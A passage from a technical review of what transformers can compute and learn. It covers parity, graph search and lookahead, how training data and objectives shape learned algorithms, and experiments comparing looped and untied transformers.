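| Written reasoning can approximate counts that looping cannot | Some counting problems have efficient approximations only with randomness |

A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would also settle the next two rows, because NC¹ lies within both NL and TC¹. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described that separation as widely believed but unproved. The conjecture about counting is much less secure, because many theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace efficient randomised ones. If a strong form of this expectation is correct, there is no gap between the two.

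AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory later in 2026, but none of these five. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but that result concerns circuits that add and multiply, not threshold circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first lower bound on Boolean circuit size that grows faster than the input. The bound is for deciding whether all the items in a list differ. A constant-depth circuit can do this by comparing every pair at once, so the bound can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

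*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that OpenAI published the proof with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly rest on this conjecture. Wide acceptance is therefore weaker support for the conjectures in the table than it might once have seemed.

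### Parity is easy to compute and hard to learn

A proved bound on what a network can compute does not determine what it learns in training. For example, the two-layer transformers of Ye and colleagues could have followed nine hops but learned to count edges. A better-studied example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Parity lies in TC⁰, and researchers have built transformers by hand that solve it. Yet while recurrent networks learn it easily, transformers learn it with difficulty, and what they learn on short strings tends to fail on longer ones.

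Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty by counting how many single-bit changes would alter the answer for an average input. For the parity of n bits the count is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For deciding whether 1s are in the majority it is about √n, and for reporting the first bit it is 1. They proved that when the count grows in proportion to n, a transformer that computes the function sits in an extremely narrow minimum of the training loss. On long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights ruins the answers. Gradient descent is unlikely to settle at such a point, and a solution that is slightly off will fail once inputs are long enough.

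Their experiments agreed with the theorem. In networks trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the loss minimum for parity narrowed steadily as the strings got longer, while the minimum for less sensitive functions hardly changed. When the network wrote down the running parity after each bit, the minimum stayed wide even at about 300 bits, because each step combined only one new bit with the previous result. The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the course of training, and it covers transformers whose attention runs in both directions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds the same high sensitivity in multiplication and in graph reachability, the task behind the eight-hop puzzle.

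Parity is a serious problem for using circuit classes to predict what networks will learn. It is less damaging to the broader idea that serial steps matter, because the remedy was to add more of them. Hahn and Rofin speculate that the difficulty is a general limit of parallel computation at bounded depth. If they are right, serial steps matter partly because they make an algorithm easier to learn, even when a shallower circuit could compute the same function.

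Comparisons at equal depth are harder to reconcile with the view. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that looped transformers tracking shuffles learned to work through them at a constant rate per pass, although a much faster parallel method, based on doubling, was available in principle. Ordinary transformers learned the parallel method. Among the language models of Saunshi and colleagues, the one that looped four layers six times beat the untied 24-layer model on reasoning primitives. Both models took the same number of serial steps, so that number cannot explain the gap.

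## The view that training data and objective decide

An ordinary transformer can learn to search if training rewards it. On this view, a network learns whichever method lowers its training loss most easily. If counting edges gives the right answer on nearly every training example, the network will count edges, whether or not its layers repeat. It will follow edges if only that works and it has enough layers. A comparison between architectures would then mean little unless the training data ruled out shortcuts.

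### Building graphs without shortcuts

The main evidence comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges, a start node and a goal node reachable from it, and the network must output the next node on a path between them. The network outputs nothing before its answer, so any search has to be internal.

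They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network has to search before it can tell which way to go. If the start in the eight-hop puzzle is node 2 and the goal is node 8, the network must choose between node 3 and node x. The goal is six hops away, but the branch through x ends after two, so the network can rule x out in two steps and the lookahead is 2.

Random graphs seldom require much lookahead. In the naive distribution, as Saparov and colleagues call it, each node has between one and four parents, chosen at random from the nodes before it. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs in graphs with 41 nodes. In the star distribution, several chains of equal length lead from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Stars can require a long lookahead, but they all have the same simple shape.

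In the balanced distribution, the generating program sets the lookahead L in advance, and every value of L is equally common in training. The program draws a chain of L edges from the start to the goal. It then attaches other chains to the start, each L or L + 1 edges long, so that none ends early enough to reveal the answer. At this stage the start is the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. A network could exploit both facts, so the program adds a chain that leads into the start, as well as extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. It is more likely to connect these to nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with a lot of them. Finally, it shuffles the node names.

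Saparov and colleagues trained one six-layer network on each distribution, with 883 million examples. The network trained on naive graphs often failed at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included such graphs. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. Only the network trained on balanced graphs, with lookaheads of up to 20, was nearly perfect on all three kinds. They repeated the experiment with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" in place of edges, and training proceeded similarly.

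This method removes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Cheng and Zhang's edge-count shortcut, for instance, came from a standard way of generating puzzles. High accuracy on balanced graphs could still reflect a shortcut nobody noticed. The network's success on naive graphs, which have different statistics, makes this less likely, and so does an analysis of its internal computation.

### How the trained networks merge paths

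Saparov and colleagues traced individual answers back through the layers. They changed one attention weight at a time to find which attention steps mattered for the answer. They then used activation patching, with altered node names and positions, to find what information each of these steps used. For each of 2,000 graphs, they linked the steps from the first layer to the last to produce a diagram of the computation.

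Nearly all the diagrams fitted path merging, the method that solves the eight-hop puzzle in three steps. Each node's hidden state stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer can double this set by using attention to add the set stored at one of the farthest nodes in it. In one network, the sets instead recorded which nodes could reach the current one, so the search ran backwards from the goal. The same analysis found no path merging in an untrained network. An ordinary transformer trained on chess also shows signs of look-ahead, so such methods may not be confined to artificial graphs.

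A network trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but failed on larger ones. Five perfect doublings would have covered 32 hops, but many of the network's merges did not combine the largest sets available. It had more layers than it needed for the training graphs, so it could merge sets inefficiently and still solve them. The network learned to search about as far as training required, which supports the view that training decides but also shows how limited the learned search can be.

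### Matching the training graphs to the network's depth

The suitability of training data depends on the network. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that counted edges instead of following them, and attributed this to training graphs that were too large. If a training graph contains two connected nodes twelve hops apart, a network that can follow paths of at most nine hops cannot trace the path between them. It can predict the connection only from other features, such as how many edges each node has.

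Ye and colleagues proved that each layer's weights in a simplified transformer split into a part that follows edges and a part that uses only edge counts. Training graphs with separate pieces weaken the second part, because it wrongly predicts connections between nodes with many edges in different pieces. Connected graphs that are too large for the network strengthen it. When they removed every graph with a distance above nine from the training data, a standard two-layer transformer generalized to the pairs of chains it had failed on before.

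A few oversized graphs in the training data did no harm, but one-layer networks, which can cover three hops, generalized poorly to longer chains when no training graph went beyond two hops. Adding layers without changing the data did not help. Training and depth are hard to separate as explanations because, according to the theory, training on the same graphs can lead a deeper network to follow edges and a shallower one to count them.

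### Changing what the network has to predict

The training objective can also determine whether a network looks ahead. Suppose a model must write out the whole path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the goal. In standard training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each node. Once the path has entered an arm, every node has only one outgoing edge, so the model can predict each remaining node by looking up that edge. Only the choice of arm requires look-ahead, and that is one prediction per example.

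In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on star graphs with two paths of five nodes each. With the standard objective, accuracy stayed at chance (50%) however many examples they used. When the model had to predict the next two nodes at once, accuracy reached 100% with half a million examples. The second prediction came from an extra output layer that they did not use at test time, so the same architecture produced the answers in both cases.

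The benefit varied with the task. On 3-SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one predicted token to 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. For a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest possible star, Huang and colleagues proved that the first layer learns to attend to the goal and the second learns to follow an edge backwards from it. Predicting the goal directly gives the first layer its own training signal, whereas the standard objective entangles the signals for the two layers.

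*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that standard next-token training can also succeed if the examples change slightly. Small transformers failed the unmodified task even on stars with nine nodes, but they could learn it when the training data mixed arms of different lengths, or when the target was sometimes a node partway along an arm. Frydenlund argues that such changes supply smaller versions of the same problem, from which a network can build up to the full one. This would also explain why the networks of Saparov and colleagues learned to search, since their training graphs varied in length and shape.

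However, all these remedies failed as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also found that networks could fail to link the two ends of an arm even when they had no choice to make. The difficulty may therefore lie more in piecing together shuffled edges than in planning, and Frydenlund warns against treating graph puzzles as a stand-in for search in general.

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from a task without a list of edges, in which a network explores a hidden tree. The environment supplied the candidates and noisy scores for them, so the network only had to select which one to explore next. Transformers trained from scratch on the records of standard search algorithms learned to imitate those algorithms. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, did about as well as choosing unexplored candidates at random, and its reasoning mode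 did worse. Further training on search records improved it substantially without changing its architecture. However, the experiment tested only selection, and the record of the search was in the text.

### Difficulties with larger graphs

Balanced training data were not enough for networks to learn the task reliably on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per network. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task, defined as reaching 99.5% accuracy in training, fell almost to zero. The data were built the same way at every size, so removing known shortcuts does not ensure that training will find a search algorithm.

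Making the models larger did not solve the problem. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner than small ones, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. A design closer to that of current language models, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones, had the same difficulty.

In the main runs, these networks had a hidden size of 16 and one attention head per layer, whereas language models have hidden sizes in the thousands. Saparov and colleagues varied the size widely in their scaling experiments, but they accept that much larger models might still acquire the ability. They also suggest trying looped transformers or a curriculum that starts with easier problems.

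Larger models do help on some graphs, though perhaps not by searching. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on facts about a single graph, which the networks had to store in their weights. In some graphs, the nodes formed a grid, and one node could reach another exactly when none of its coordinates was larger than the other's. Larger models learned these grids better, but gained much less on graphs made of separate chains. A network that has learned the coordinates of a grid can compare two nodes without tracing any path, so these gains are not evidence of search.

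Having networks write out the search made it easier to learn, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a depth-first search, three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size they tried. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. In another version, the network first picked a visited node that still had an unvisited neighbour and then named such a neighbour. It picked nodes well, but on large graphs it was poor at naming neighbours, even though this takes little more than looking up an edge and checking whether the node at its end is new. This fits Frydenlund's suspicion that handling the edges is a large part of the difficulty.

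The kind of search written out in the training data also affects how well a model generalizes. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares two models trained on 200,000 shortest-path problems with worked solutions. One model learned from efficient solutions, and the other from equally correct but inefficient ones that resembled depth-first search. Only the second generalized reliably to new graphs. The paper attributes this to an inductive bias of the transformer. If that is right, the effect of training data depends partly on the architecture.

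### A proof that training can produce depth-first search

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that, under restrictive assumptions, gradient-based training leads a transformer to learn depth-first search. The transformer writes out the search one node at a time and goes back only when the current node has no unvisited neighbours. The paper provides Lean proofs of all its theoretical results.

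Their results about depth concern what a network can compute. On dense graphs with N nodes, a single layer can carry out this rule only if the product of its number of attention heads, width and numerical precision grows at least in proportion to N². With two layers, this product need only grow in proportion to N log N. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that each edge and each past move is available at a single position. The second layer compares the current node with the edges and the nodes already visited.

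Extra layers can let a network look ahead. A network with k layers (k ≥ 3) can prioritise neighbours that can reach the goal in at most 2ᵏ⁻³ hops. In the eight-hop puzzle, node 3 is five hops from the goal. A five-layer network of this kind can check only four hops ahead, so on reaching node 2 it might try x first. A six-layer network can check eight, so it would go straight to node 3.

The theorem about training covers only the two-layer network, which has no look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer by hand and trained only the part of the second layer that determines which tokens attend to which. The training data consisted of one graph under every renaming of its nodes. In this graph, one node has several dead-end neighbours, and the example search visits each dead end and returns to that node before backing out of it. The initial weights also had to be small and slightly uneven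 in a prescribed way. If they start completely uniform, the part of the network that handles going back may never become active.

They proved that, under these conditions, the network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with N nodes and at every valid stage of a search. The weights that favour unvisited neighbours grow about twice as fast as those that favour going back, so the network goes back only when it has nowhere new to go. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the measured growth rates closely matched the predicted ones.

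Strikingly, training on a single graph shape can produce a rule that works on all the others. But so much of the network was set by hand that little was left for training to determine. The search also takes place in text, except for the look-ahead. That is the only internal search in the paper, and the training theorem does not cover it.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related result for a network that explores a hidden tree and learns from its successes. Training on trees of depth 1 can make the network arbitrarily accurate on such trees, but its success rate on deeper trees falls exponentially with depth. When training also includes trees of depth 2, the network learns a depth-first search that works on deeper trees too.

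### Attention and gradient descent

Attention may itself favour a form of internal optimization. In 2023, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* that transformers perform well because of "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". They mean that a transformer constructs a learning objective from its input and then optimizes it within a single forward pass.

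Linear regression shows why attention is suited to this. Take example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model that predicts w·x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

Linear attention computes a sum of this form. It compares the current token with each earlier one by taking the dot product xᵢ · x, then adds up the values yᵢ weighted by those products. An attention layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

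To test the hypothesis, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next element in sequences that followed simple rules. The early layers joined each element to the one before it, producing example pairs like those above. Networks with one layer of linear attention learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The prediction errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers closely matched those of a more elaborate optimization algorithm run for three and seven steps.

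These results are evidence against the idea that only recurrence favours iterative algorithms, because the transformers had no loop. They are weaker evidence that attention in particular favours them, since that would require showing that other architectures learn such algorithms less readily from the same sequences. The researchers later described the process as a product of minimising next-token prediction error, which gives training a larger role. The process also refines a single estimate, so it is not search in the narrower sense.

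## Does sharing weights change what is learned when depth is equal?

Looped and untied networks of the same effective depth should learn the same tasks if only serial depth matters, but different things from the same data if sharing weights also matters. In 2026 two groups compared them on tasks where the experimenters knew every intermediate result, so they could examine how the networks reached their answers as well as how often they were right.

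### Following a chain of hops

Sesodia and colleagues gave each network the edges of a 16-node cycle in random order, a start node, and a number of hops between 1 and 15. The network had to output the node that many hops after the start node. If the cycle contains 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, the answer for start node 3 and four hops is 9. A cycle has no branches, so the task requires following edges but not rejecting candidates. Training never rewarded correct intermediate nodes.

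The main comparison was between a four-layer block run eight times and a 32-layer network with untied weights. Each was trained from five random starting points (seeds), and a run counted as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step.

| Learning rate | Looped: seeds that solved the task | Untied: seeds that solved the task |
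|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Serial depth cannot explain the result at the highest rate, since both networks apply 32 layers. Other splits of the 32 layers fit the same pattern. Networks with two layers run sixteen times, or eight layers run four times, solved the task in at least four of five seeds, while those with sixteen layers run twice never did. Depth was still necessary, because no network with an effective depth of eight or less solved the task.

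At a learning rate of 0.0003, however, the untied network almost matched the looped one. At the highest rate, it also learned the task in two of five seeds when the training loss included predictions from layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as the last layer. So the untied architecture can represent a solution, and gradient descent can find it. The table supports the conclusion that the looped network learns the task over a wider range of learning rates.

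That range may reflect differences in optimization more than differences in the algorithms learned. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned tied and untied language models separately. As the number of passes rose from two to eight, the best learning rate fell for the untied models but barely changed for the tied ones. A rate that suits a tied model is therefore likely to be too high for a deep untied one. With two passes, separate tuning and the same computation per token, the untied model reached a loss of 3.256, compared with 3.270 for the tied model.

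Sesodia and colleagues also tried a longer cycle, with 32 nodes instead of 16, where going backward is never shorter. In the 16-node cycle, fifteen hops forward lead to the same place as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight steps. They trained three seeds of each network at a learning rate of 0.0003, at which both had learned the smaller task. One looped seed could reliably follow six hops, one could follow a single hop, and one could follow none. All three untied seeds managed one hop. The difference at this size comes from a single looped seed, so it is suggestive at best.

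### The staircase

The internal comparison is more informative than the scores. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes at every layer to identify each node on the path, using the hidden state just before the answer. At a learning rate of 0.0003, both networks solved the 16-node task, so failure can't explain a difference between them. For a four-hop question, the successive nodes first became readable at layers 7, 12, 16 and 20 in one looped seed, and at layers 26, 28, 29 and 30 in an untied seed. The looped network seemed to work along the path step by step, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase, whereas the probes could read almost nothing from the untied network until its last few layers.

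The number of hops the network made per pass depended on how many passes it had. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block with sixteen passes moved about one hop per pass in two of three seeds and finished by the twelfth pass. An eight-layer block with four passes made several hops per pass. The looped networks also seemed to move forward even when going backward would have been quicker. On a twelve-hop question, probes could decode all twelve nodes of the forward path, although four steps backward would have reached the answer.

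In one exception, a seed of the looped network answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly although six of the seven intermediate nodes never became readable. In another, the untied networks that received a training signal at intermediate layers also developed a staircase, though with less regular steps. As in the grown models of Kapl and colleagues, the pattern does not strictly require shared weights.

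A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues also applied activation patching. They ran a looped network on two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes, copied the hidden states near the answer from one run into the other after a given pass, and ran the remaining passes. In two of three seeds, copying after the second pass was enough to make the network give the answer to the prompt the states came from every time. In the third seed, it took until the sixth pass, but in all three the answer depended on these states.

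A stricter test copied the state from a prompt with a different cycle. If the state simply recorded the current node, the network receiving it should continue from that node along the cycle in its own prompt. This happened more often than chance (6%) in only one of five seeds, and in at most 19% of cases. So the patching doesn't establish that each pass looks up the next edge from the current node, which is the simplest interpretation of the staircase.

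A similar difference in timing appears in a task without hops. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares networks with 44 or 88 layer applications that had to recall facts from their weights. Nearly all of them ended up recalling the facts equally well. In the looped networks, the measure of how much could be read out reached half its final value 23% to 65% of the way through the computation. In the untied networks, this happened at 81% to 88% when the width was equal, and at 93% to 99% when the number of parameters was roughly equal. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one run per setting, but the gap is large and holds under both controls. Part of the gap may arise because a looped block has to accept its own output as input, which may keep its intermediate states closer to the format in which the final answer appears.

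### Differences other than weight sharing

Sesodia and colleagues' looped networks differed from the others in two further ways. They received iteration embeddings, which are learned vectors that mark the number of the pass, and they began training with certain weights at zero, so that each layer at first passed its input through unchanged.

The embeddings are probably not the explanation, because three of four looped seeds still solved the task without them. Sesodia and colleagues report no such test for the zero initialization, which is the most serious gap in the comparison. They adopted the method of Kohli and colleagues, who used zero initialization because deep networks with shared weights are hard to train. When Kohli and colleagues used ordinary initial values, five looped runs that differed only in their seed ranged from solving longer chains when given extra passes to gaining nothing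 from them. If initialization matters this much to looped networks, it could matter as much to a 32-layer untied one, and an untied network that also started from zero might have learned at 0.001.

Kohli and colleagues also trained larger untied networks, with 8, 16 and 24 layers. These could answer questions with more hops than a four-layer network, but fewer than looped networks of the same effective depth. An untied network needs several copies of the facts to answer such questions. In Sesodia and colleagues' task the edges are in the prompt, and an untied network needs copies only of the rule for following them, so sharing should help less there.

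### How fast a loop works through a sequence

Zhang and colleagues studied looped transformers on a task that several quite different algorithms can solve. The network reads a series of shuffles and, at every position, must output the combined effect of all shuffles so far.

Three objects start in the order ABC. Move *a* swaps the first two places, and move *b* swaps the last two. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a* turns ABC into BAC, then BCA, then CBA. The correct output at each step is the combined effect of the moves so far: "swap the first two", "move the first object to the end", then "swap the first and last". Order matters, since applying *b* before *a* would give CAB instead of BCA. Mathematicians call a complete set of such shuffles a group, and the combined effects are the sequence's prefix products.

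A network could go through the sequence one shuffle at a time, or it could double the number of shuffles combined at each step, which would handle 32 shuffles in five steps. Some groups also allow shortcuts that take the same number of steps however long the sequence is. Zhang and colleagues found that every looped network that learned S₄, the group of shuffles of four objects, solved the sequence from left to right rather than using either faster method. The solved part grew by a steady number of positions per loop.

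The speed depended on the training budget. If n is the length of the training sequences and T is the number of loops the network may use on them, the solved part advances by about

v ≈ n / T positions per loop.

When the sequence length is 32 and the network runs 16 loops, v is 2 positions per loop. The network has solved positions 1 and 2 after the first loop, positions 1 to 16 after the eighth, and all 32 after the last. With 32 loops v would be 1, and with eight loops it would be 4. For S₄, schedules that required 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 positions per loop produced median speeds of 0.51, 1.00, 2.00 and 4.00.

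The same formula tells an experimenter how many loops a new input needs. A network with v = 2 needs 24 loops for a sequence of length 48, and with fewer it fails at the late positions while getting the early ones right. In one set of networks, average accuracy on sequences of length 32 rose from 69% after eight loops to 95% after twelve. (It fell again with many more loops, an example of overthinking.)

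The law has limits. On a harder group, networks that needed 4 positions per loop managed only about 2.5. On parity, they never went slower than about one position per loop, however many loops they had, presumably because handling one bit at a time is already easy. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown faster solutions to be equally easy to train. Still, the pattern agrees with the staircases of Sesodia and colleagues, whose networks also took more hops per pass when they had fewer passes. In both studies, the weights were shared throughout, and the training budget determined how much each pass did.

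### Why measurements have to come early

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhang and colleagues defined a convergence time. For an input of length n that the network solves, τ(n, i) is the first loop after which its answer at position i no longer changes. They looked at how the largest of these times grows with n.

| Method | Loops needed at n = 16, 32, 64 | Growth of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | the same number each time | none |
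| Doubling | 4, 5, 6 | log n |
| One position per loop | 16, 32, 64 | n |

To check the measure, they built networks that received one new symbol per loop, and so had to work serially. On parity, τ grew by exactly one loop per symbol, as expected. They also replaced the hidden state at one position after one loop and watched which answers changed. Only answers at later positions changed, and positions the network had already solved were unaffected by corruption earlier in the sequence. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the speed v they had measured separately. This is good evidence that the left-to-right progress is part of the computation and not only a pattern in the readouts.

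Many earlier studies tested whether successive loops resemble each other, or whether skipping one does any harm. These measurements are uninformative once the network has converged to a state that its block leaves unchanged. Every further loop then returns the same state, so any two of these later loops look identical and skipping one has no effect.

Suppose two networks run for 40 loops on 32 shuffles. One uses doubling and finishes after five loops, while the other takes one position at a time and finishes after 32. Both are idle from loop 33 on, so comparing their later loops can't distinguish the two methods. Zhang and colleagues saw this in practice with 64 networks trained on two simple tasks. Fifty of them solved enough inputs for a test of skipping, and in all fifty, skipping a loop preserved every correct answer. Yet accuracy on longer inputs ranged from zero to perfect across all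 64. Success on long sequences was predicted by how far a network's solved part had reached by the end of its budget on sequences of training length.

### Equal width or equal parameters

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing changes which algorithm training selects, with ordinary (untied) transformers learning doubling and looped ones learning to progress from left to right. Their evidence for looped transformers is strong. For untied transformers, they rely mainly on earlier work by other researchers, who trained them differently. Their own control compares accuracy but not convergence times, so it can't show which algorithm the untied networks learned.

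In this control, every network applied twelve layers, but the number of *distinct* layers varied. With one distinct layer, the same weights were applied twelve times. With two, the pair was repeated six times. With twelve, each layer had its own weights, so the network was untied. The table gives the average share of positions that the networks got right on sequences of length 64, twice the training length. A₅ is the group of the 60 reorderings of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps.

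| Group | Held equal | 1 layer (tied) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S₄ | parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅ | width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A₅ | parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At equal width, the untied network did slightly better than the fully tied one on both groups. The two networks have the same capacity per layer and use the same amount of computation, but the untied one has about ten times as many parameters. Sharing weights therefore did not improve accuracy enough to make up for the lost parameters, though it may still have a useful bias that the extra parameters outweigh.

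With parameters equal, the fully untied network did worst on S₄, and every network with three or more distinct layers failed to learn A₅. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that weight reuse is an essential inductive bias. But to keep the total constant, they had to make the untied layers narrower. A layer's parameters grow roughly with the square of its width, so splitting one layer's parameters among twelve leaves each with about 30% of the original width. A layer that narrow may be unable to store how the 60 permutations in A₅ combine, wherever it sits in the stack. So with a fixed number of parameters, it is better to use one wide shared layer than twelve narrow ones, but that could be true even if sharing had no effect on which algorithms a network tends to learn.

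Networks with two distinct layers beat the fully tied ones in all four rows, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more sharing is always better. But the differences are small, and each entry has only three seeds. Success also depends on chance even under good conditions, since only 8 of 22 looped networks learned A₅ when they had one loop per position. If the success rate were similar here, all three seeds in an entry would fail about a quarter of the time.

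In language modelling, too, the result depends on what is held equal. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) uses a cleaner control, in which the untied model is the looped model with a separate copy of the block for each pass, initialized in the same way. At equal width, the looped model's loss was about 0.013 higher. When the researchers widened the looped model until it had about 80% of the untied model's parameters, its loss was lower in all twelve pairs of runs, by 0.005 to 0.017, but it also used 15% to 22% more computation. These results are not evidence of a large advantage from sharing itself, at least for predicting text.

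### Two groups that are equally hard in theory

Zhang and colleagues' results on larger groups are more directly relevant to the serial-depth view. The group S₅ contains all 120 shuffles of five objects, and A₅ contains the half that are even. Computing prefix products is among the hardest problems in NC¹ for both groups. If circuit classes predicted what networks learn, the two should be about equally hard for a looped transformer to learn.

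Looped networks could learn A₅ and handle sequences twice as long as those in training, but none learned S₅ under the standard schedule, which starts with short sequences and gradually lengthens them. They began to struggle with S₅ at sequences of two shuffles. To combine any two members of a group, a network has to learn the group's composition table, which has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries for A₅ and 120 × 120 = 14,400 for S₅. The smallest networks learned the S₄ table in about 500 training steps and the A₅ table in about 4,000, but had not learned the S₅ table after 40,000. A larger network learned the S₅ table in 6,500 steps.

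Zhang and colleagues next trained networks of this larger size on pairs of shuffles until they had mastered the table, then introduced longer sequences. All ten networks learned S₅ and got at least 92% of sequences of twice the training length entirely right. The difficulty had been learning the table and how to chain shuffles at the same time. The architecture and the number of loops available per symbol stayed the same, so the order of the training data decided whether an iterative algorithm appeared.

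Partial solutions may also play a role. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained untied four-layer transformers on similar problems with sequences of length 100. On S₅, the networks were exact only near the start. After that, they could mostly tell only whether the combined shuffle was even or odd, which leaves 60 possibilities, and their accuracy was about one in sixty. A network can do this by counting the odd shuffles, without tracking their order. A₅ contains only even shuffles and has no comparable partial solution, and the networks stayed at chance on it. Networks trained on S₅ may settle on counting odd shuffles, although this doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' looped networks had trouble with a single pair.

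These untied networks apparently did not learn to combine long sequences by doubling, although one might expect ordinary transformers to do so. But four rounds of doubling would cover only 16 positions, so the networks were too shallow for a fair test.

Learning the algorithm seems to be harder than keeping it. Zhang and colleagues retrained networks that had learned A₅ with one loop per position, this time with far fewer loops, and all four kept the left-to-right method and doubled their speed. Other networks were forced to work serially from the start by revealing one symbol per loop. This worked for parity but failed on A₅, even though some networks had learned A₅ without being forced.

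### Different operations from the same weights

The argument for weight sharing assumes that a block will tend to do the same thing each time it runs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using looped networks that had to follow eight hops through a ten-node graph. Training scored only the final answer.

Researchers applied the network's output layer after every loop to see which node it would have named. Of twelve networks with eight loops, five moved steadily at about one hop per loop. Two others moved two hops per loop for four loops, then held the answer for the last three. One network with six loops started with steps of two hops and finished with steps of one. All these networks had a single block, so any difference between loops must come from the hidden state that enters the block.

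To show this directly, Wu and colleagues froze the mixed-speed network and trained linear maps that adjusted the hidden state before one extra loop. Each map acted on each position separately, so it could not look up an edge itself. One map made the next loop advance one hop in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it, and another made it advance two hops in 98.2% of cases. The number of hops depended largely on the attention patterns. Copying these from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three networks. However, when the one-hop map was applied three times in a row to the mixed-speed network, it was right in only 58% of cases.

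A network with shared weights can therefore do different things on different passes, as Saunshi and colleagues' theorem about imitating a stack of different layers would allow. This weakens the inference that a network which repeats one block learns one rule. Still, the operations in Wu and colleagues' networks were similar, since each moved some number of hops along the same graph. A preference for reusing what a block has learned could produce a set of related operations as easily as a single one.

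The available operations depended on how the networks were trained. In each of five matched pairs, one network was trained only on the final answer, and the other was also trained to make a hop at every loop. After stepwise training, linear maps could make the next loop advance one hop in every case, but two hops in only 13% of cases. After training on the final answer alone, they could make it advance one hop in 67% of cases and two hops in 51%.

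*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that in Huginn, a large looped language model, the average effect of a pass on the hidden state is nearly identical from one pass to another, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. This need not contradict Wu and colleagues, who found differences that depend on the particular state, because an average over many inputs can hide such differences. A network also produces near-identical passes once it has converged, as Zhang and colleagues proved. In their effect on the final output, however, passes through the same layer of Huginn were no more alike than passes through different layers.

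### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would measure which algorithms tied and untied networks learn, as well as their accuracy, when both solve the task. The untied network could be built as in *Truncate or Not?*, with a separate copy of the block for every pass and the same width and initial weights. Both networks would need the same iteration embeddings, and each would need its own learning rate at every depth. Because learning A₅ depends so much on luck, dozens of seeds would be better than three or five.

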